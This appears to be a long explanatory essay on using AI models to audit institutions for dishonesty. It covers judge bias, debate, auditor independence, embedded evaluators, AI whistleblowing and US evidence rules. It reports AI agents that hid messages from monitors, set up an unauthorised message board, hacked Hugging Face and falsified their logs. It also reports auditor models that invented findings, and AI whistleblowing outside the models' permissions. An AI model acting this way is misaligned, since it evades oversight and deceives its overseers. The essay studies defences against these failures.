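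None of these experiments involved findings about an institution, but the precaution takes little effort. A regulator can remove the auditor's name before asking a second model to review its finding. It can also have a third model rewrite all the findings in one style. Chen and colleagues found that a similar step cut one small model's bias from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points. Rewriting can change what a finding alleges, for example by turning "unexplained" into "deliberate", so somebody has to check each rewritten finding against the original.

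### Petri's grid and the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

A regulator can separate the model that gathers evidence from the model that judges it, and try several models in each role. Anthropic did this when it introduced Petri, its tool for testing AI models. It used five models both to stage the tests and to judge the results: two from OpenAI (GPT-5 and o4-mini), two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1) and one from Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro). With 25 combinations and 111 scenarios, each model under test received 2,775 scores.

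Of the judges, the two Claude models gave the most similar ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed fairly well with both the Claude and OpenAI models. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini) as better behaved than the other judges did, but its ratings of the remaining models were closer to theirs. Anthropic calls this only slight evidence of bias. GPT-5 may have favoured related models, or it may have applied the same standard of acceptable behaviour that they do. Either way, an audited institution would benefit from a judge in the same model family as its own AI systems.

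Other differences had nothing to do with loyalty. As a judge, o4-mini gave mostly extreme scores and rated worrying transcripts too leniently, perhaps partly because Anthropic had written the judging instructions with Claude Opus 4.1 in mind. When Gemini 2.5 Pro staged the tests, it confused its role with that of the model under test about 10 percent of the time. A regulator using only one judge could easily mistake such a quirk for a fact about the company. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.75 to 0.85, so small differences between judges mean little.

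In the shutdown case, the regulator could have three models search the logs and then have each model judge all the findings, with the models' names removed. If all three accept that three runs are missing but only one accepts that the omission was deliberate, the claim of intent is the weak part of the accusation.

In 2025 two competing developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, also evaluated each other's models directly. Anthropic used automated testing agents to look for behaviour such as whistleblowing and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. According to Anthropic, anyone can approximately reproduce the results with Petri's published scenarios. That makes a competitor's criticism much easier to assess, because an outsider can rerun the tests without relying on the competitor's honesty. But the exchange covered only how models behave in tests,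 and gave neither company access to records that could show whether the other had lied to the public.

### Rivals and colluding models

A competitor has a motive to accuse its rival, but it may also have the expertise to find what a friendlier auditor would miss. A regulator can use the competitor's model to look for evidence while giving less weight to the model's conclusions. The regulator can also compare the findings of two auditors with opposite motives.

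Suppose the company controls one auditor from the earlier examples and a rival controls another. The company's auditor reports only overwhelming evidence, and accuses 20 percent of dishonest institutions and 0.5 percent of honest ones. The rival's auditor accuses 95 percent of dishonest institutions and 30 percent of honest ones. If their errors are independent and 2 percent of institutions are dishonest, an institution accused by both has a 72 percent probability of being dishonest. If only one auditor accuses it, the probability is about 5 percent, whichever auditor that is. The 72 percent figure is probably too high, because both auditors read the same log and their errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

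Competitors can also be too gentle. Two developers that expect to test each other every year may both prefer mild reports, even without agreeing to this, because a harsh report invites retaliation. A regulator can make such restraint harder by choosing the tests itself and publishing all the results.

The models may also collude without their developers' knowledge. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research showing that AI agents can hide messages to each other in ordinary text. A model that wrote a misleading safety report could in principle include a phrase that another copy of itself would recognise as a request to keep quiet. The two copies might not need to agree on the phrase beforehand, because each could predict what the other would choose.

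AI control researchers have proposed several defences. A third model can paraphrase the text before the auditor reads it, which may destroy a hidden signal. Investigators can sample several answers and compare them, and they can use a weaker model that they have better reason to trust. In an audit, the regulator can also require each model to submit its finding before it sees any other model's. The regulator should keep the original records alongside any paraphrase, because a finding has to cite the company's actual words.

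### Debate as prosecution and defence

Two models can also debate an accusation instead of giving separate opinions. They argue opposite sides before a judge who knows less than they do. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute. A debate over the shutdown accusation might go as follows.

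1. The regulator states one precise question: did the author of the safety report know about the three failed runs?
2. It assigns one model to prosecute and another to defend. Both receive all the records. The judge, who may be an official or a weaker model, sees only the passages they cite.
3. Each side presents its case and gives an exact location for every quotation. Ordinary software checks the quotations against the files.
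4. Each side answers the other for a fixed number of rounds.
5. The judge estimates the probability that the accusation is true and names the records that decided the matter.
6. The models exchange sides and repeat the debate before another judge.

The prosecution might argue that anyone who wrote the report would have opened the test log. The defence could cite the maintenance ticket and answer that a loose cable on bench B caused the three failures. The prosecution might then point out that nobody opened the ticket until after run 41, although runs 17 and 29 had already failed. This detail, which neither opening argument mentioned, is useful to the judge, but it concerns when staff noticed the cable, not what the report's author knew.

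The last step tests whether one model is simply better at arguing. If the same model wins whichever side it argues, the regulator has learned more about that model's skill than about the company's honesty. Copies of one model would argue both sides with equal skill, but they may overlook the same evidence.

### What the debate experiments found

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports an early large experiment in which judges answered questions about stories they could not read, much like a regulator without access to a company's files. Two models that had the text argued for different answers and could quote from it. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent when they had only the question. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 percent.

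More recent results are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares judges' answers before and after a debate and controls for answers the judges already knew.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |

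A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if debate had no effect. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could therefore be due to chance, but there is no sign that debate helped it. People improved considerably but were still wrong more than 40 percent of the time. Their accuracy on related topics rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but the p-value was 1.0, so this result is not evidence of a lasting benefit. A regulator should test a judge on cases with known answers before assuming that debate improves that judge's verdicts.

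The gap in ability between judge and debaters also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four games in which a weaker system supervised a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in skill, but success in all four games fell as the stronger system improved. The 2026 paper studies a narrower use of debate, in which a weaker model decides whether to reward a stronger model's answer. Its judges can see the problem and the proposed answer, while a judge of institutional dishonesty may not have seen the records.

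Models have also become very persuasive. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The study doesn't show that AI can make a judge believe a lie when an equally skilled opponent is answering. But a company or an accuser with a much better model than its opponent's could win the debate on skill alone.

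### Long arguments with a hidden flaw

*Debate update* (2020), by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, describes debates in which a dishonest side presents a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it. Even if the honest side is equally skilled, it may know that the conclusion is wrong without being able to find the mistake.

Suppose the defence presents a 200-step statistical analysis which concludes that the three failed runs were faulty measurements, and one step is wrong. The prosecution has good evidence against the conclusion but can't tell which step is wrong. It can honestly say only that any given step has a 99.5 percent chance of being right. If the judge rules against the prosecution for failing to name the error, the company will be cleared. But a judge who distrusts all long arguments will treat honest companies unfairly when the true explanation is complicated.

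Spot checks help little here. A judge who verifies 20 of the 200 steps at random has only a 10 percent chance of finding the single mistake, and would have to verify 190 to have a 95 percent chance. Prosecutors can use the same trick. A claim that staff concealed failures across 40,000 messages may depend on hundreds of small judgments about tone, and a defender who knows the claim is false may not be able to say which ones are wrong.

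The judge can instead ask for an easily checked consequence of the conclusion. If a faulty sensor on bench B caused the three failed readings, other tests run on that bench at about the same time should show odd readings too. The regulator can look at those readings without following the 200 steps. If they are normal, the defence has to explain why before the debate continues.

### When to return to the documents

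A debate should stop as soon as the two models disagree about something that a document or calculation can settle, because another round only gives the more persuasive model another chance to convince the judge. If they dispute whether run 29 failed, the judge should open the log, and if they dispute a percentage, somebody should recompute it.

When one side relies on a document that the other hasn't seen, the regulator should pause the debate, give both sides the document and check where it came from. If the company refuses to release it, the judge should give no weight to its model's description of the document.

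Debate is most useful when both sides accept the records and disagree about what follows from them. For example, they may agree that, two days before publication, the author received an email with the full log attached. The prosecution can argue that the author must have opened it, and the defence can reply that the message had nine attachments and arrived during a holiday. Either argument may lead the regulator to check another record, such as the mail server's download log. If the download log shows that nobody opened the attachment, further debate can't make the email support the charge.

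## Who appoints and pays the auditor, and who can receive its report

To settle a dispute between two models by reading a document, a regulator needs access to that document. The terms of the auditor's appointment usually determine whether the regulator has that access, what questions the auditor may ask, and who may read its answers.

The firm that operates an AI auditor earns fees and can lose clients, even though the AI itself doesn't. If the company in the shutdown case pays a firm to run an AI auditor and may hire a different one next year, the firm has a reason to write a lenient prompt. The best evidence of how much this arrangement matters comes from an experiment with human auditors in India.

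### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting industrial plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the regulator. No firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, less than the measurements usually cost, so some auditors were presumably inventing their readings.

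The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants over two years, starting in 2009. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a reformed system with four parts. The table's last column lists a possible equivalent of each part for AI auditors.

| Part of the reform | In Gujarat | With an AI auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | A lottery chose the auditor, and the plant had to accept it | The regulator draws the operator and the model by lot |
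| Payment | A central pool paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work | A central pool pays the operator, including its computing costs |
| Back-checks | Engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later | Somebody else examines the original records again in a random sample of audits |
| Pay for accuracy (second year only) | The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000 | The operator earns more if the second examination confirms its accusations and its clean reports |

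The researchers also arranged unannounced back-checks at plants under the old system, which showed that 29 percent of audits there falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. Under the reformed system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to make such a false report.

Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time, and these firms reported more honestly under the new terms. Plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

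The four parts were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that pay for accuracy helped by itself, and they expect the parts to reinforce one another. For example, if nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately. The reform also did little to get more plants to submit audits. In each year, roughly 30 percent of plants under either system submitted none.

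Back-checks are probably the easiest part to use with AI auditors. A regulator that rechecks a random fifth of all audits has an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of rechecking at least one of ten audits in which the operator skimmed the records. Repeating an AI audit is cheap, but a second model may make the same mistakes as the first, so people should do some of the rechecking.

A lottery would stop the company from choosing a lenient operator. It would help less if every operator used the same model family, because the company would then face the same blind spots whichever operator it drew. Even with central payment, the audited company may be a large customer of the model's developer, a conflict of interest that didn't arise in Gujarat. Pay for accuracy has to count false accusations as well as missed offences, because an operator that earned a bonus for each offence it found would have an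 incentive to use the prompt "Find anything the company is concealing".

### Rules for independence

Gujarat's old audits would have counted as third-party audits. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) warn that this label can cover very different arrangements, including audits by a consultant the audited company hires. They propose looking instead at five features of an audit: who chooses its target and scope, how independent the auditor is, what access and legal protection the auditor has, what standards the auditor follows, and what must happen after the auditor reports.

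The last feature matters because a company can misuse even a sound audit. Raji and colleagues describe how Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised that it was "100% accurate" across demographic groups according to a method from the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim did not address the legal challenges over how the company had collected people's faces. The company in the shutdown case could similarly advertise that an AI auditor had found no errors in its 40 published runs.

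In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose more specific rules for audits of leading AI developers. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Anyone moving between an AI company and an auditor would have to observe a cooling-off period. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop for a favourable auditor, since other auditors would demand the same access. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

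For an AI auditor, financial disclosure should cover the model's developer as well as the operator. A company could privately try five models on its own records and then hire the operator of the one that found nothing. Standard terms would not prevent this, but assigning auditors by lottery, as Gujarat did, would.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see the inner workings of models, training processes and governance records, and to interview staff. A few members of the audit team could go to the company's premises to read the most sensitive material. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company provides. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth are not yet feasible. Several of the paper's contributors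 work for organisations that evaluate AI companies and so would gain from more demand for audits, but the proposed rules would bind those organisations too.

Raji and colleagues put more weight on outsiders who have no contract with the company. Journalists, academics and civil society groups uncovered some of the worst known failures of automated systems, and a scheme that gives access only to approved auditors could exclude them. These outsiders also need protection against retaliation.

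### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

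The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and added one of their seven questions. The scope excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident and the agents' continuing intrusion into its systems after 13 July. The Decoder lists the access that METR considers necessary to investigate such an incident thoroughly, and the investigators had less than that.

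| What METR says investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
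| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None. The origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

OpenAI supplied all the logs. The investigators could request more but could not retrieve anything from its systems. The company first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, it added a larger set from a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board.

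The investigators then tested whether the set of transcripts was complete. They drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's activity. It is a good test because a company that removed some transcripts would also have to remove the matching messages to hide the gap, but its weakness is that both records came from OpenAI.

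The investigators could not verify several things. OpenAI said it had not redacted the transcripts, and they saw no sign that it had. The agents had tampered with some of the records, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, showed a command or result that differed from what had happened. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator permissions that probably would have let them delete messages. The investigators thought deletions were unlikely to have changed the data much, but they could not rule this out. They could have checked if the board's digests had been sent to an outside witness every hour.

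METR took no fee, though the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It also limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The report states at the top that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

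The investigators stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. An unpaid auditor can still depend on being invited again, much as Gujarat's auditors depended on getting further contracts.

The investigators also had to rely on AI auditors, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. This choice alone would put the audit near the bottom of the weakest-link grading described earlier. One AI auditor missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators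 asked for a second review, the reviewing model suggested that the first review had overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the plan.

The investigators noticed no outright lies but were not confident they would have caught one. They say that nobody could have done a similar investigation in six days without AI. An outsider can therefore put more trust in findings that the investigators checked against the logs by hand than in their general impression of how the agents reasoned.

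### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, with "employee level" access, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Later that month leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that it encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord doesn't specify who pays the evaluator, what the evaluator may see or whom it reports to.

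The evaluators had asked for such an arrangement. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that access will achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or companies ignore their findings.

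Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture may still do honest work, but a harsh report could put its joint business with Anthropic at risk as well as its fee.

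On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. On 20 October and 5 November it published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate.

OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the timing of publication.

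However, the terms give OpenAI considerable control. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo will spend four months at the company, but that OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and chooses which staff Apollo may interview. METR's assessment is narrower than the one it proposed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers involved.

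NPR reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

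Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the programme may well satisfy the White House accord but does not fulfil Altman's promise of employee-level access. That seems right, because an employee who could talk only to approved colleagues would have little chance of learning about a practice those colleagues wanted to hide.

The rule about contacts matters more because of a dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in October. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports both accounts, and outsiders can't yet tell which is right. Balesni also says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators who depend on interviews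 will learn less from them, whichever account is right.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the law will require developers of the most advanced AI with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. If developers also choose and pay their auditors, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's old system, in which audits were compulsory too. Unannounced back-checks would be a sensible addition, as would a rule that the auditor, not the developer, writes the public summary.

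### Where an AI system can send its own report

An outside evaluator has to know what to ask for, but an AI system already working inside the company may come across evidence without looking for it, and then needs somewhere to send it. *AIs as Whistleblowers* gives the example of an AI agent that is improving a company's training software. The agent opens a permissions file and discovers that an outside account can reach unreleased models. It traces the change to the user who gave it the task, who has also switched off the alerts for unauthorised access. Telling the user would warn the likely culprit, so the agent should report the evidence through the company's whistleblowing channel and otherwise keep quiet about it.

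The essay predicts that such reports will become more important as AI takes over research work, because employees may no longer know enough about daily operations to notice misconduct. Under the proposed instructions, the AI should decide whether to report a suspicion by weighing how likely and serious the misconduct is, what context it may lack, whether it can investigate without alerting anyone, and how much time investigating would take from its assigned task.

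Who should receive the report depends on who is involved. If one engineer left the three failed runs out of the safety report, the company's compliance department could deal with it. If the directors ordered the omission, an internal report would go to people who answer to them. Reporting to an external recipient, such as a regulator, avoids this problem but might expose trade secrets or bring unjustified scrutiny on the company. The essay leaves open when a report should go outside the company, and whether an AI system should contact the police if the internal channel is compromised and no regulator has a channel for such reports.

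The essay also proposes that the agent keep its evidence in a workspace that whistleblowing reviewers and the company's monitoring systems can open but the suspected user can't. The agent would leave its reasoning about the suspicion out of the text the user sees.

### Objections to reporting channels

False reports could far outnumber true ones and waste reviewers' time. The author proposes measuring how reliable AI reports are, aiming for AI whistleblowers no worse than human ones, and acting on their reports as little as possible until then. This caution protects the accused, but a company could also use it as an excuse to leave a true report unread. A reviewer could at least open the cited records, which harms nobody if the report is wrong.

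A company could also sabotage the channel, and the essay offers no real remedy. As a partial solution, the company's software could automatically enter a digest of every report in a witnessed log before any manager could stop it. The regulator would then know how many reports to demand.

Embedded evaluators could also receive the auditor's report. They already work inside the company under confidentiality terms, so a report to them is less likely to leak than one to a regulator or a newspaper. But if the rule for unapproved employees at OpenAI also applied to AI systems, the company would learn of each report before an evaluator could discuss it with anyone.

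A different risk of hidden workspaces is that an AI system with goals of its own could use one to plan something its developer would want to stop. If nobody reads its reasoning, the developer loses an important warning sign. The author replies that the workspaces should stay open to monitors even when users can't see them. The Hugging Face incident is a reason to insist on this, because the agents set up an unauthorised message board, and at least a fifth of those whose transcripts the investigators read showed a clear interest in falsifying their own records. But monitors don't solve the problem if the suspect runs the monitoring team, so at least one reviewer should work outside it.

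The author accepts that whistleblowers would find less if monitors already read everything, but values whistleblowing as a second line of defence in case somebody compromises the monitors. The author answers privacy concerns by saying that the AI would use only the access it already has, and that AI companies are planning far more extensive monitoring anyway. This answer is less reassuring outside AI companies, where employees may not expect a system that sorts their files to report on them.

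Companies may refuse to adopt a system that could report them. One suggestion is therefore that the law may have to require channels for AI reports, as it already requires whistleblowing policies for human employees.

### What developers currently allow

Anthropic treats whistleblowing by Claude Opus 4.7 as unintended. It observed the behaviour only in scenarios that placed the model inside an organisation deliberately concealing serious harm. According to *AIs as Whistleblowers*, OpenAI's published specification requires its models to control and disclose the side effects of their own actions, such as deleted files. That rule doesn't cover misconduct by a user or the company.

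By Anthropic's standard, a Claude model that emailed the regulator about the three failed runs without permission would be malfunctioning, even if everything in the email were true. The accused company could therefore dismiss the email as a known software fault. The regulator should still ask for the test log, because the model could be right about the number of runs even though it broke its developer's rules.

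## What courts and regulators can do with an AI finding

If the auditor in the shutdown case emails the regulator about the three failed runs, the evidence the regulator can present determines what it may do next. In the United States, an accusation passes through roughly five stages, each requiring more proof than the last.

| Stage | What the accuser must show | The shutdown case |
|---|---|---|
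| Tip | Nothing | The email names a test log and three entries |
| Demand for records | That the records are relevant to an investigation within the regulator's powers | The regulator orders the company to keep and hand over the log, the maintenance tickets and drafts of the safety report |
| Pleaded allegation | Specific facts that would make the charge plausible if they were true | A complaint cites page 12 of the report, the 43 log entries and the dates of the failures |
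| Admissible evidence | That each item is relevant and authentic and, if it is an expert opinion, reliable | The log goes before the court. The auditor's opinion about intent probably doesn't |
| Proof of liability | That the charge is more likely true than not or, in a criminal case, true beyond reasonable doubt | The product failed, the omission misled buyers and, under some laws, the company knew |

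### Acting on a tip

A regulator can treat the email as police treat an anonymous letter. In 1978 police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received a letter alleging that Lance and Sue Gates sold drugs. It predicted that she would drive their car to Florida and that he would fly down and drive it back. Officers confirmed that he flew there and set off north by car the next morning. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the letter alone would not have justified a search warrant, but that the letter and the confirmed details together did. The regulator could similarly confirm that the safety report lists 40 runs and that the owner of the test bench billed for 43.

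A regulator needs less evidence to demand documents than to conduct a search. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that an agency may investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated", or even to make sure that it isn't. A false alarm at this stage takes up some of an honest company's staff time. A regulator that knows most of its AI tips are wrong should still start with a narrow demand, for 43 log entries rather than every email the company has sent.

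The regulator should also tell the company at once to preserve its records, including the auditor's system prompt, model version and transcripts. In federal court, a party must keep relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If the company then deletes electronic records to keep its opponent from using them, the judge may tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to the company.

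Journalists and researchers can't demand records, and collecting data themselves may be legally risky. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) cites an auditor who called the law probably the biggest barrier to such work, because a federal computer-crime statute can cover violations of a website's terms of service. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court declined to apply the statute that way to research, but according to the paper, the worry has persisted.

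### Fraud inferred from statistics

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, which the defendant can ask the judge to dismiss before the two sides exchange evidence. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they make the claim plausible. A plaintiff alleging fraud must also specify who made which false statement, when and how, but may allege in general terms that the speaker knew it was false.

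The data-analysis company Integra Med Analytics tested how far statistics can meet this standard. It sued hospital operators under the False Claims Act, which lets private parties sue over false claims for government money and keep a share of any recovery. Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, pays a hospital more for a stay if the patient has a serious complication, such as respiratory failure. Integra compared Medicare claims across hospitals and alleged that some operators reported such complications far too often for the claims to be honest.

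In 2020 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of Integra's suit against Baylor Scott & White Health, a Texas hospital group. Medicare's administrators had changed the coding rules and told hospitals there was nothing wrong with using every code the medical records supported. The court found the figures equally consistent with fraud and with Baylor following this advice sooner than its competitors. Other hospitals' rates had later risen too, which fitted the innocent explanation.

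Integra did better at first against Providence Health & Services, a large group based in the western United States. The trial judge let most of the case proceed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision because Integra had not ruled out the obvious alternative that Providence and its consultants were better than others at coding properly for higher payments. Neither appeal decision is binding precedent, but both courts treated an unexplained pattern as insufficient when a lawful explanation was readily available.

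The same objection could be raised against an AI auditor's report, based on 40,000 messages, that staff avoided putting test failures in writing. The company may have told engineers to record failures in a separate system. The accuser would have to address that possibility in the complaint, which would be much stronger if it included a few messages that such an instruction can't explain. The three missing runs are easier to plead because the accuser can name each one. But if the failures happened after the safety report's declared cutoff date, the accuser has to explain why leaving them out was still misleading.

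Under the Integra decisions, private accusers may need the defendant's internal records to rule out an innocent explanation. But they usually can't demand those records until their complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. A regulator can demand them before filing a case. An outsider whose only evidence is a statistical pattern may therefore achieve more by taking it to a regulator than by suing.

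### How courts test expert and machine evidence

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that offers an expert's opinion must show that it will help the judge or jury, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, that it comes from reliable principles and methods, and that the expert has applied them reliably to the case. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), federal judges have considered whether anyone has tested the expert's method, what its known error rate is, and whether other experts have reviewed and accepted it.

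Experts who rely on AI have to meet the same standard. An article reprinted in the May 2026 agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, describes *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a patent case in Delaware. The defendant's damages expert had used two software tools to estimate what eight patents were worth. He could not explain how one tool calculated its scores. He understood the other, which its maker advertised as AI-powered, but he gave all its inputs equal weight without a reason. One input was the number of inventors on a patent, which the judge thought a "dubious" sign of value. The court excluded his testimony. The article also discusses *Matter of Weber*, in which the expert could not recall what he had asked Copilot.

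The law is less clear when no expert testifies. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a forthcoming article in which Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, argues that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. His title refers to a "hearsay solution". Hearsay rules restrict the use of statements made outside court, largely because nobody can cross-examine the person who made them. The committee, however, thinks these rules probably don't apply to AI output, since an AI process couldn't be cross-examined anyway.

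In the shutdown case, the regulator can avoid much of this difficulty by leaving the AI out of its evidence. The company's own log is generally not hearsay when offered against the company. A qualified person can compare digests and certify that the regulator's copy matches the original. An ordinary witness can then read out the 43 entries and the passage in the safety report that lists 40. The auditor's reliability matters only if the regulator wants to use the auditor's opinion, for example that the omission was deliberate.

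### What Rule 707 would require

Proposed Rule 707 would close the gap that Bellin describes. The version published in August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert but that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. Such evidence would have to satisfy the four requirements of Rule 702. The proposal exempted the output of simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers.

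After more than 70 written comments and two hearings, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised the draft. The new version refers to "artificial intelligence" and restates the four requirements instead of citing Rule 702. It would also require reasonable notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

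A note to the draft lists points for judges to consider. A regulator that wanted to offer the auditor's finding might answer them as follows.

| What the draft note tells judges to consider | What the regulator could offer |
|---|---|
| Whether the inputs were good enough for a valid result | Signed records showing that the auditor read all 43 entries |
| Whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances | Error rates on test logs with known answers, under the same system prompt |
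| What records the system keeps, and whether others can reproduce the output | The full transcript and the results of repeated runs |
| Whether independent evaluators and the opponent have access to the system | Tests by someone other than the developer, and a licence for the company's experts to run the model |
| Whether the opponent knows enough about how and why the process works | The prompt, the searches and the list of files |

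If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the note advises judges to exclude the evidence in most cases. A party could overcome the exclusion by having an expert describe the system's training and by proving a low error rate. But when dishonesty is rare, most of an auditor's accusations can be wrong despite a low error rate, so the judge should also ask about the base rate of dishonesty.

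The auditor's claim that the omission was deliberate would be especially hard to validate. Testers can build logs in which they know which runs failed, but they can seldom be sure whether an omission in a real report was intentional.

### Objections to Rule 707 and its status

Most commenters thought the published wording was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, pointed out that an ordinary computer printout is literally machine-generated. Williams (2026) reports in *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* that the Justice Department considered Rule 702 sufficient and thought the proposal addressed speculative future needs. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, feared that courts would start to demand expert-level proof for surveillance footage and location data. Williams reports that others warned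 the cost of technical experts would favour rich litigants. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

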